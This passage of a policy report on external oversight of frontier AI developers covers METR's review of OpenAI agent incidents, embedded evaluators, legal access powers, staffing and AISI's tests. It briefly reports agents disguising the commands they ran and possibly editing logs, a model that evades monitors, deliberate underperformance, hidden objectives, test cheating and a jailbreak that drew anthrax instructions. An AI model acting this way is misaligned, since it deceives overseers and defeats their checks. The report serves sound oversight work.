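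The logs were not entirely reliable either. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind and no sign that agents had rewritten their records on a large scale, though it couldn't rule that out. Overseers now have to consider whether the model could have edited the logs, as well as whether the company might have.

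Leicht, who writes about AI policy, complains that the evaluators got "all of six days" and then had to explain everything they weren't allowed to examine. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. Leicht is right about the restrictions, which OpenAI could impose because it had no obligation to let anyone in. But OpenAI twice chose to extend the review, and no outsider had previously published such a detailed account of how a developer's agents went wrong.

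METR also acknowledged that its own incentives influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It depends on good relations with developers, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident.

### AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can trust a review like METR's. At higher levels, the auditor must see more and accept fewer claims without checking them.

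At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can vouch mainly for the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level reached in current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.

AAL-2 requires the auditor to use more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The auditor assesses risk across the whole company, so its conclusions can cover areas such as security and internal use. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

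AAL-3 and AAL-4 are goals for research, because neither is yet technically or organisationally possible. Auditors would assess the full range of a company's relevant systems, processes and risks, making fewer assumptions at each level. At AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

METR's review doesn't fit neatly on this scale. The reviewers saw far more of the models' reasoning than most outside testers do, but they studied only one incident and had to accept OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that the research model was unavailable. Their report is strong evidence about the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, but it can't support a general judgement about OpenAI's safety testing. That would require a review closer to AAL-2.

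The AAL scale would be most useful in a law or contract. A phrase like "an independent audit", the sort used in the AI Accord, could mean almost anything, but requiring AAL-2 would at least oblige the company to open records beyond those of a single model. Someone would still have to check that the auditor had done the work, because a company could otherwise advertise a high level based on a lenient audit.

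The levels also don't last. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. If an auditor had approved OpenAI's test environment in the spring, for example, that approval should have lapsed as soon as a model reached the internet in May, though someone would have had to tell the auditor.

### Evaluators inside the company

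An auditor who works inside a company might find things out without having to be told. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) describes the practical arrangements as a desk, an access badge and a laptop.

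Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that the idea was great and that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). He promised more details soon.

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators within days. They came from Accenture, a consulting firm that also works with Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. Accenture may well keep the two teams apart, but it could still lose other business with Anthropic over a critical safety report.

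Anthropic has since given employee-like access to a team from METR, which takes no money from Anthropic, and has begun talks with several other organisations. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include embedded evaluators. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff for the same job. OpenAI still says it will bring in outside evaluators, but there is no easily found announcement naming a team embedded there.

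"Employee-like" access is a vague standard because employees at a frontier developer don't all see the same things, and few can open every project, read the board's papers or copy a model. Even if METR's reviewers had been given the same access as OpenAI's researchers in August, they could not have used the model behind the break-in. A contract should name the systems, message channels, meetings and models that evaluators can reach, and provide a way to add new ones. It should also specify whom evaluators tell when they find something and how much notice the company must give before ending the arrangement. A public contract or common standard that settles these points is hard to find.

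Leicht wants the American government to back private embedded evaluators instead of sending in its own people. Evaluators would read OpenAI's internal chat, look through logs and ask executives for meetings, and they could directly contact officials with the power to intervene. He expects staff would stop talking if government inspectors joined their channels, whereas they already know and trust people at organisations like METR. He also thinks it is dangerous to give political appointees such a close view of private companies.

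The trust that gets staff to talk to evaluators can also make evaluators lenient. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some employees of AI developers, and that people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company staff, NPR reports. Leicht acknowledges the risk of capture, but argues that evaluators could be tougher once the government required companies to admit them. Such a requirement would ease the fear of losing access but do less about friendships, for which he suggests rotating evaluators between companies.

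A small team of evaluators also can't watch a company with thousands of staff and many more AI agents. They would need automatic alerts, such as a copy of every security warning that involves a model, and the freedom to choose which to pursue. They would have to judge those warnings better than OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff does little to help overseers if staff are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's review. He wrote that the company told him in person that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but that it did not specify anything he had said or done and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes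 his reply that "talking to METR was my job".

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that their dismissals would discourage former colleagues from speaking openly, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

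OpenAI gives a different account, saying an investigation confirmed that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broken clear policies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the blogger thezvi. The company said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and remained committed to outside evaluators.

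Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, because the company has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons not to discuss former employees' conduct in public. It also has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But current employees know only that two of the three say the company objected to their contact with evaluators, and they may become more guarded whether or not OpenAI acted fairly.

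The law offers little protection for this kind of contact. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people within the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators. An access agreement could fill some of the gap by stating that staff may answer any question within the evaluator's remit, and by providing a shared system for handing over documents that logs who sent what. The developer should also have to tell the overseer before it dismisses or reassigns one of the overseer's contacts, and let the overseer interview that person and see the evidence in confidence.

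### Contracts, licences and legal powers

METR's access depended on an agreement with OpenAI. An agreement is the quickest way to get access, and it can cover details a legislature would not think of, such as how fast reviewers may process data. But the developer can refuse to sign, narrow the questions or decline to renew. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

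A regulator can make access a condition of a licence. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, it could refuse to approve a release until the company had opened its records. This gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate just before a launch. It does little to secure access to models the company doesn't release, unless the law also requires a licence for training or internal use.

A statutory power lets an overseer demand access even if the developer wants nothing in return. The EU's AI Office can already require documents and access to a model, and fine a company that refuses. ControlAI's draft would let British inspectors enter a developer's premises. American legislators would have to take more care over entry, because the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an owner turns them away. The courts make exceptions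 for a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, but might not extend them to AI developers. A law could provide for quick warrants so that a refusal did not delay an inspection for weeks.

The best arrangement is probably a contract backed by a statute. The overseer and the developer would agree on the practical details, and the overseer could use its legal powers if they failed to agree or the developer broke the contract. This would also make the contract fairer, because both sides would know what would happen if negotiations failed.

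### What a developer may withhold

Any workable law will let developers refuse some requests, so it has to define the grounds for refusal and specify who decides. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is a useful comparison because it handles secrets at least as sensitive as a developer's. Only a minister can refuse it information, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 allows two grounds.

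The first ground covers "sensitive information" that the minister thinks the committee should not see, in the interests of national security. The Act defines this as details of the intelligence agencies' sources and methods, information about particular operations, and anything from a foreign government that doesn't consent to its disclosure. The second ground is much looser. A minister can withhold information that he or she would consider it proper to keep from an ordinary select committee, for reasons that need not involve national security.

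An AI law could borrow the rule that someone senior must take responsibility for a refusal. A named executive would have to sign it and give reasons, and a judge or regulator who could see the material would settle any dispute. The law should not copy the second ground, because developers could use a similar clause to withhold whatever they don't normally tell outsiders, which is most of what an overseer needs. The foreign-government exception would also need limits. Developers rely on contractors and business partners, and without limits a partner could keep overseers out of a test environment like Irregular's by refusing consent.

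Legally privileged documents are harder for overseers to obtain. Lawyers often direct the investigation of a serious incident, which lets the company argue that the resulting documents are confidential legal advice. OpenAI has an extra reason to be careful about sharing such documents now that California is suing it over the Hugging Face break-in. American banks can give privileged documents to their federal supervisors without losing the right to withhold them from anyone else, and Congress could extend the same rule to AI developers. Even without that rule, an overseer could insist on the original logs and messages, because sending an existing record to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged.

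Trade secrets are a good reason to control who sees the information and what that person can do with it, but not a strong reason to refuse access altogether.

### Weights, trade secrets and dangerous findings

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model and strip out its safeguards, so an overseer should very rarely hold a copy. The overseer can test the model on the developer's computers, and its staff can examine the weights on the developer's premises if they need to. However, the developer might record the test questions and use them to train its next model. The overseer could keep its most important questions for a separate, sealed system that the developer supplies but can't monitor.

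Overseers are also targets for attackers. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An institute with records from every frontier developer would be a far more attractive target, because one break-in could expose them all. It should keep as little as possible on its own computers and store each developer's material separately.

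To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. METR and OpenAI used private and public versions of the same report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. Readers of the public version lost some detail, but METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted otherwise.

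Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. METR's experience is a reason for caution, because its analysis agents often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR's reviewers could check the agents' work against the original transcripts, but an auditor who received only a summary would have no way to notice such omissions.

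Some findings are dangerous to share, such as a working attack on a browser or the missing step in a recipe for a pathogen. Because few people need the details, an evaluator can tell the developer how to reproduce the problem, give a government agency what it needs to judge the threat, and tell everyone else only how serious it is. Ways to evade a developer's monitoring call for similar care, because future models will learn from public text and could learn from an account of how an earlier model evaded its monitors.

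### Signs of partial access

Developers seldom refuse access outright. They are more likely to provide it late, only in part or for too short a time, often for innocent reasons. An overseer still needs to notice these limits, because gaps in the evidence weaken a report even when no one intended them.

During METR's first two visits, its reviewers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection left out many agents that had used the message board without obviously attacking anyone. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board and produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. From the larger set, METR learned that "PHASEONE", a name that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent directing much of the others' work. METR had previously taken it for a stage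 in a project. The new transcripts arrived on the last visit, less than two weeks before publication, and METR could not repeat some of its earlier experiments on them.

METR also had a good test for missing records. The reviewers took 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated from the results that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. Any overseer that receives two related sets of records can do something similar, for example by checking whether every alert in a security log has a matching entry in the test records.

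A difference between the tested model and the released one is harder to spot. The developer may keep training a model while outsiders test it, or give them a version with different safeguards or a smaller computing budget. The overseer should ask for unique identifiers for the tested and released versions, along with a list of differences between them. It can also rerun a few of the developer's tests. If its scores differ from the developer's by much more than chance would produce, the two probably used different models or settings, and the developer should have to explain the difference.

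Lack of time is the easiest problem to document. SecureBio reduced the scope of its Astra assessment and disclosed its lost day under AEF-1, the voluntary standard for testing conditions, so readers can take the short deadline into account. Even the 30 days in the American executive order would be too few if the overseer received the model on the first day and the logs on the twenty-fifth. A law should start counting the days only when the overseer confirms that it has everything it asked for.

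## Building and keeping technical competence

Access to a developer's records is of little use if nobody on the overseer's staff can interpret them. METR's reviewers noticed that OpenAI's first batch of transcripts was incomplete, but a less competent team could have drawn confident conclusions from less than a quarter of the evidence.

People with these skills are scarce, and most of them work for AI companies. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An overseer has to recruit some of these people, bring in others on loan or under contract, and retain their knowledge after they leave.

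### The skills, and who needs them

Test designers decide what to ask a model and what counts as success. Agents may look for ways to cheat, as they did in ExploitGym, so a good designer tries to cheat on a test before giving it to a model.

Machine learning engineers run the tests and maintain the software. They must also get the best performance out of a model, or the test will understate the danger. Security specialists measure hacking ability and check that the test environment is sealed. Biologists and chemists judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon, since a fluent answer can contain a mistake that only a person with laboratory experience would notice.

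Few AI researchers have learned the skills auditors use to check a company's claims. Auditors trace those claims back to the original records, choose samples the company can't predict, and document their work so that someone else can repeat it.

Overseers also need someone who can assess a safety argument, in which a developer explains why it considers a model safe enough. The developer might argue that the model can't do something dangerous, that its safeguards would stop most attempts if it could, and that monitoring would catch the rest. The reader has to find the weakest step and ask how anyone would know if it failed.

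Board members and legislators need this last skill and enough knowledge of auditing to ask where the evidence came from. They can leave the rest to staff. A board member who has never written code can still ask how OpenAI counted refusals in its biology test, who selected the transcripts that METR read, or what result would have stopped a release. But if nobody on the board can judge the answers, it will depend on its chief scientist, which is another reason to give two or three seats to specialists.

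### How AISI recruited

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best evidence that a government can hire technical staff. It had recruited over 30 at an early count and now has more than 100. A Bloomberg column in Mint reports that many took a pay cut to join from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets around civil service pay scales by splitting salaries into a base salary and a "technical allowance". Its September 2026 job advert, *Misuse Red Team*, lists five levels. The lowest pays £65,000 to £75,000, and the highest pays £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 allowance. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, though recruits who plan to stay for only two years might well prefer more of that money in cash.

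Even £145,000 is far below what developers pay. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, and that some call their time there a "tour of duty". AISI can instead offer early access to models from several rival companies and direct influence on government, which no single developer can match.

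Applicants for technical posts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews, according to the institute's *Careers*. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, describes a pilot of "Class Approvals" that allowed faster hiring while keeping the usual interviews and oversight. He thinks some well-meant civil service practices, such as hiding applicants' names and using standard interview panels, can make it harder to spot unusual technical talent. An overseer that abandons these practices should find other ways to prevent favouritism, because interviewers in such a small field often know the applicants.

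Security clearance is harder to work around. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but the ordinary levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A biologist who has just arrived from California could therefore be allowed to test a model but not to read the intelligence on who might misuse it. An overseer could pair newcomers with cleared colleagues, though some jobs would then take two people.

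### Keeping people

AISI has had at least three directors in three years. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 AISI had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). That September Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair and took a second role advising the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

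The research leadership of the AI Security Institute (AISI) has also changed. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that it had been his favourite job so far, but that he was leaving for family reasons to return to the San Francisco area and start a nonprofit. Other researchers from AISI's alignment team joined him there. In October, AISI was inviting interest in the post of research director.

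Public figures on AISI's staff turnover are not easy to find, so it is hard to say whether these departures are typical. Higher pay would not have kept Irving in London. Wallich says that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. A government could fix this cheaply by promoting specialists without making them managers.

An overseer can manage with staff who stay only a short time if it plans for their departure. At least two people should know how each important test works, and a departing employee should overlap with a successor for a month or two. The overseer should also keep its own records of every assessment, including the mistakes. Otherwise a new team may have to rediscover how a developer's systems work while a release deadline approaches.

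Competition for staff will probably get worse, partly because a new government unit will need many of the same specialists as AISI. The October budget gave £40 million to the National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

### Secondees, contractors and expert panels

An overseer can borrow people instead of hiring them. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, advertised a post as a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months. Working in government is less risky for secondees because they have a job to go back to. They also bring recent knowledge of how another organisation works. The overseer usually reimburses some or all of their salary.

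Staff on loan from developers would know the most, but they raise the conflicts of interest described earlier, could not assess their own employer, and take what they learn back to it. American agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under a 1970 law, but it doesn't cover ordinary companies, so CAISI could not use it to borrow an engineer from OpenAI. It might work better for overseers to send their own evaluators to spend a year inside a developer, learning its methods while remaining on the overseer's payroll.

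Contractors suit specialised work that comes up only occasionally. AISI brought in SpecterOps, an American security company, to help build the simulated network for its December 2026 tests. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in testing models for risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. A contractor can start within weeks and charges for a defined piece of work. But an overseer that can't check the work may pass on the contractor's errors, and if it contracts out all its testing, its staff may gradually lose the ability to tell good work from bad.

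Expert panels give governments advice from people who would not take a full-time government job. The EU's scientific panel can have up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They advise the AI Office on test methods and on which models pose systemic risks. They can also issue formal alerts about a dangerous model and ask the Commission to demand information from the model's developer.

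Panel members work part-time and can't enter a developer's offices on their own authority, so they would probably learn of a problem inside the company from published research or a released model. The independence rule also excludes the people with the most recent experience. Panels are better suited to reviewing an overseer's methods once or twice a year than to assessing a model in the four weeks before its release.

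### Advisers to legislators

Legislators need a different kind of help because their main job is to decide what to ask and whether the answer is adequate. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, has a small permanent staff who write short, neutral briefings, often with doctoral students on temporary placements. Outside experts review the drafts. The office can explain how developers test models, but it has no right to see confidential results and no team to run tests.

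Commons committees can also hire specialist advisers, usually academics, to work a limited number of days on an inquiry, which costs very little. An adviser who knew how frontier testing works might have spotted the questions missing from Chi Onwurah's September letter. But an adviser can only suggest questions, and a committee that meets for two hours may not have time to ask them.

The United States once had a much larger body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972. By its last years it had about 200 staff and cost a little over $20 million a year. Its board was split equally between Republicans and Democrats, and between the House and the Senate. In 1984 OTA published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later the defence secretary, doubted that weapons in space could provide a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles. The Pentagon asked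 OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA had outside experts review it and then stood by it.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, after Republicans won both chambers and set out to cut Congress's own costs. Critics had also complained that its studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to influence votes. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive it by funding it again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has had a science and technology team since 2019, but the agency's main job is still auditing.

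A revived OTA would have to work faster, because developers now release several models in the time one of its old studies took. It could answer narrow questions within days and leave long studies for subjects that change slowly, such as how to organise inspections. It would also be more useful if its staff could read CAISI's confidential results and tell members which of the witnesses' claims those results contradict.

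Basic training can reach far more people. A course on frontier AI that Wallich developed with an AISI colleague has reached over 400 civil servants. It may help them recognise when they need an evaluator, though it won't turn them into evaluators themselves.

### Research, joint tests and AI tools

An overseer also needs to do some research of its own, because if it only copies a developer's methods, it will repeat their flaws. The AI Security Institute studied the limits that testers place on how much computing power an agent may use during a task, and found that raising these limits changed both the agent's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. An overseer that accepted a company's limits without question could repeat its tests exactly and still underestimate the model.

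Research requires computing power as well as people, and Hatheway estimates that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing capacity. Government institutes can buy or rent what they need, while METR has relied heavily on free credits from developers. Research can also take staff time away from routine work. AISI attracts scientists partly by letting them choose projects and publish, but a regulator needs some of its staff to run similar tests on every new model, which may be dull.

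Overseers can learn with few resources by working with a developer on its tests. AISI's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips, The Star reported in May. The team shares its findings with developers, who try to fix the problem and report back. This work teaches the testers how a company's safeguards work and makes the company's product safer. But the testers learn only about the parts that the company opens to them. AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train their best models, and strict non-disclosure agreements make it hard for staff to pass on what they do learn.

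AI tools let a small team do more. The same red team used software to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. AISI's engineers have used frontier models to search their research platform for configuration mistakes. The tools cost little, but METR's trouble with its analysis agents shows the risk of relying on them. Where possible, an overseer should analyse one developer's records with another developer's model, and have people check a random sample of the results.

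### AISI's December 2026 tests

AISI's latest hacking tests show both what a competent institute can contribute and how easily it can misjudge a model. Its staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a company's computer network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Unlike earlier AISI simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberate route for an attacker to find.

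The testers gave each model a computer on the network but no passwords, and told it to take control of the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage it. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) quotes a post by AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

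The result, from an institute with no commercial stake, supports OpenAI's own rating. Under one of OpenAI's two definitions, a model is at the Critical level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI saw something close to that. It published the result on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI released the first Astra model. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so its test did not assess OpenAI's other judgement, that those safeguards were good enough for release.

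AISI also openly described the test's limits. Nobody was defending the network, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. They had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct this and in future test attacks from outside and from inside the network separately.

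Unlike Irregular's open connection, the router mistake did no harm outside the simulation, because AISI ran the tests without internet access. Still, a well-funded institute working with an outside security firm and the NCSC made this kind of error, so any overseer should have a second team try to break its test environments before putting a model in them.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt cost $168, so a dozen attempts would cost about $2,000. Building the network took five months of skilled work, which must have cost far more. AISI now needs a harder version, and it has built a series of harder simulations since April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An overseer's budget has to cover replacing its tests as models become too capable for them.

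### Budgets and staff numbers

AISI has far more money than CAISI, its American counterpart. Mint puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million in October. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised ten times CAISI's present budget from 2027 to 2029, but an authorisation only permits funding, which Congress must provide in a separate vote.

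Comparable staff figures are hard to find. In 2025 the European Commission said the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the Office also promotes AI research and adoption. METR had a few dozen staff in 2025. Current headcounts for CAISI and for private evaluators such as Irregular and SecureBio are hard to find.

| Body | Staff | Money | Source |
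|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Mint; The Straits Times |
| CAISI | No public figure easily found | About $10 million a year; the June draft proposed $100 million | Mint; FedScoop |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not technical | About €9 million offered for outside testing help in 2025 | European Commission |
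| METR | A few dozen in 2025 | About $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 | METR |

These bodies do different jobs, so the figures don't show which is most efficient. Besides testing models, AISI funds outside research, and CAISI writes guidelines and works on standards.

### An illustrative staffing calculation

A designer can estimate how many people an overseer needs from the number of models it has to assess. The illustrative example below assumes five frontier developers, the rough number the Institute for Security and Technology gives, and supposes that each produces four major models a year, including any used only internally.

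Each assessment takes 15 people four weeks, which matches the 20 business days that independent testers often say they need. Four people test the model's hacking ability and containment, three cover biology and chemistry, three study its behaviour, three attack its safeguards, and two examine the records and the safety argument. Each person works about 44 weeks a year after holidays and training, and spends half of that time building new tests and doing research.

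| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models a year | 5 developers × 4 models | 20 |
| Assessment work | 20 models × 60 person-weeks | 1,200 person-weeks |
| Assessment staff | 1,200 ÷ 22 weeks each | 55 |
| Second team, repeating a fifth of the work | 240 ÷ 22 | 11 |
| Embedded evaluators | 3 at each developer | 15 |
| All technical staff | 55 + 11 + 15 | 81 |
| Managers, lawyers and other support staff | 1 for every 3 technical staff | 27 |
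| Cost of technical staff | 81 × £170,000 | £13.8 million |
| Cost of support staff | 27 × £90,000 | £2.4 million |
| Computing power | 20 × £500,000 | £10 million |
| Contractors and laboratory work | Fixed sum | £5 million |
| Total cost a year | | About £31 million, or $42 million |

The £170,000 covers a £110,000 salary, which is in the middle of AISI's range, plus pension, payroll tax, equipment and office space. The computing figure is a guess, somewhat above the roughly $400,000 of credit that METR's reviewers used at OpenAI.

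On these assumptions, AISI could afford the work from its existing budget. CAISI would need about four times its present funding, but well under half of the proposed $100 million. If developers produced 40 models a year, the overseer would need nearly 150 technical staff and about £54 million.

The average understates the staff needed in the busiest weeks, though. If four developers finished models in the same month, assessing the models would take 60 people, but the overseer would have only 55 even if everyone stopped building tests. It would then have to assess at least one model less thoroughly, unless the law let it extend deadlines or made developers book assessments in advance.

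Even if each technical specialist cost £500,000 a year, the overseer would need about £58 million, which is less than AISI's annual budget. The resulting pay wouldn't match developers' best offers, but it would attract more people. The main obstacle is political, because ministers would have to defend paying a tester several times as much as the prime minister.

A regulator that relied on licensed verifiers could manage with a much smaller technical staff. If it repeated only a fifth of the verifiers' work, it would need about 11 people on these figures. Those staff would still have to cover every specialism, and losing the only biologist would leave a serious gap.

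### Testing the overseer's competence

The most direct way to check whether an overseer can find problems is to plant a fault and see whether its staff notice, since qualifications and large budgets don't prove that they can. Anthropic tried this in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could use the model only through its ordinary interface, without access to its weights or training data.

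AISI ran a similar exercise on models that hide their abilities. One team trained several models, some of which deliberately underperformed. A second team could not reliably identify those models, although further training did bring out the hidden abilities. This is worrying for anyone who relies on capability tests, but an institute is much better off discovering such a weakness in an exercise than after a release.

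An outside body should arrange some of these exercises, since an overseer could make its own too easy. In Britain, Parliament could ask the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, to commission one every year. But planted faults test only for problems that somebody has already imagined, and staff may start looking for the usual tricks.

Asking a second team to assess the same model can catch other errors. Irregular, a private evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63% of its easy hacking challenges and 39% of its hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. AISI also found a large gap between the two models. But the teams used different tests, so their agreement supports the finding of a large gap without confirming either set of scores. Confirming the scores would require a team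 that hadn't seen the first results to repeat the same tests.

Accreditation works best for routine procedures. Testing laboratories in many industries follow the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which covers staff training, equipment, record-keeping and the validity of methods. Accreditors visit the laboratory and can require it to measure samples that other laboratories have also measured. AI evaluators could similarly test a shared set of models whose abilities are already known. An accredited evaluator might still choose the wrong test, so accreditation should be a minimum requirement and shouldn't replace planted faults or repeat assessments.

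An overseer could also write down the result it expects before each test and publish the prediction later. AISI disclosed that its staff were badly wrong about Zero Energy. A record of such predictions over several years would show whether the overseer's judgement was improving and whether it tended to overestimate or underestimate models.

### Whether only the developers know enough

Some people doubt that any outsider can do this work well, arguing that only a developer's own staff understand its models. The objection has some force, because knowledge of how a company trained a model can explain behaviour that puzzles outsiders, and AISI's staff lack that knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology also accepts that the American government lacks the access, methods and talent for frontier evaluations, but says the government could acquire them.

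Checking a system takes less knowledge than building it. AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and it published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. METR's reviewers needed only six days at OpenAI to explain much of what the company's agents had done. OpenAI's own on-call staff knew the systems far better but had misjudged the June alert, perhaps because familiarity can make people too ready to accept an innocent explanation.

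*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, and that regulators have limited expertise but are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. It therefore recommends starting with broad principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' skills. This would be demanding for a new overseer, which should be careful not to claim that it has judged more than its staff can understand.

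Outsiders will still need developers' help to understand how a model was trained or why a safeguard failed. An overseer can learn much of this by interviewing engineers, reading their records and asking a rival developer's former employees whether the explanation makes sense. If the overseer still can't follow the argument for a model's safety, it should report that the company has not made its case. The July incidents suggest that a company may not fully understand its own systems if only insiders can follow its argument.

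## Reporting findings and acting on them

An overseer that finds a serious problem has to report it to someone who can act on it. The developer usually sees a draft first and can point out mistakes. The final version may go to the company's board, a government department or the public, and somebody may have to order the company to fix the problem, delay a release or shut the model down. A developer that dislikes a finding can try to weaken or delay it at every stage.

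### Correcting the draft

Outside evaluators make mistakes, such as misreading a log, and need to hear about them before publication. But a company reviewing a draft can also use the opportunity to argue about tone. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after hearing OpenAI's comments. Emphasis matters a great deal when most people will read only the summary.

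METR handled an earlier disagreement more openly. It had criticised the section on AI-led research in Anthropic's February risk report, and it expected Anthropic to revise that section. METR then published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix listing the differences, so readers can see how much the exchange with Anthropic changed METR's assessment. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), kept the unfavourable verdict.

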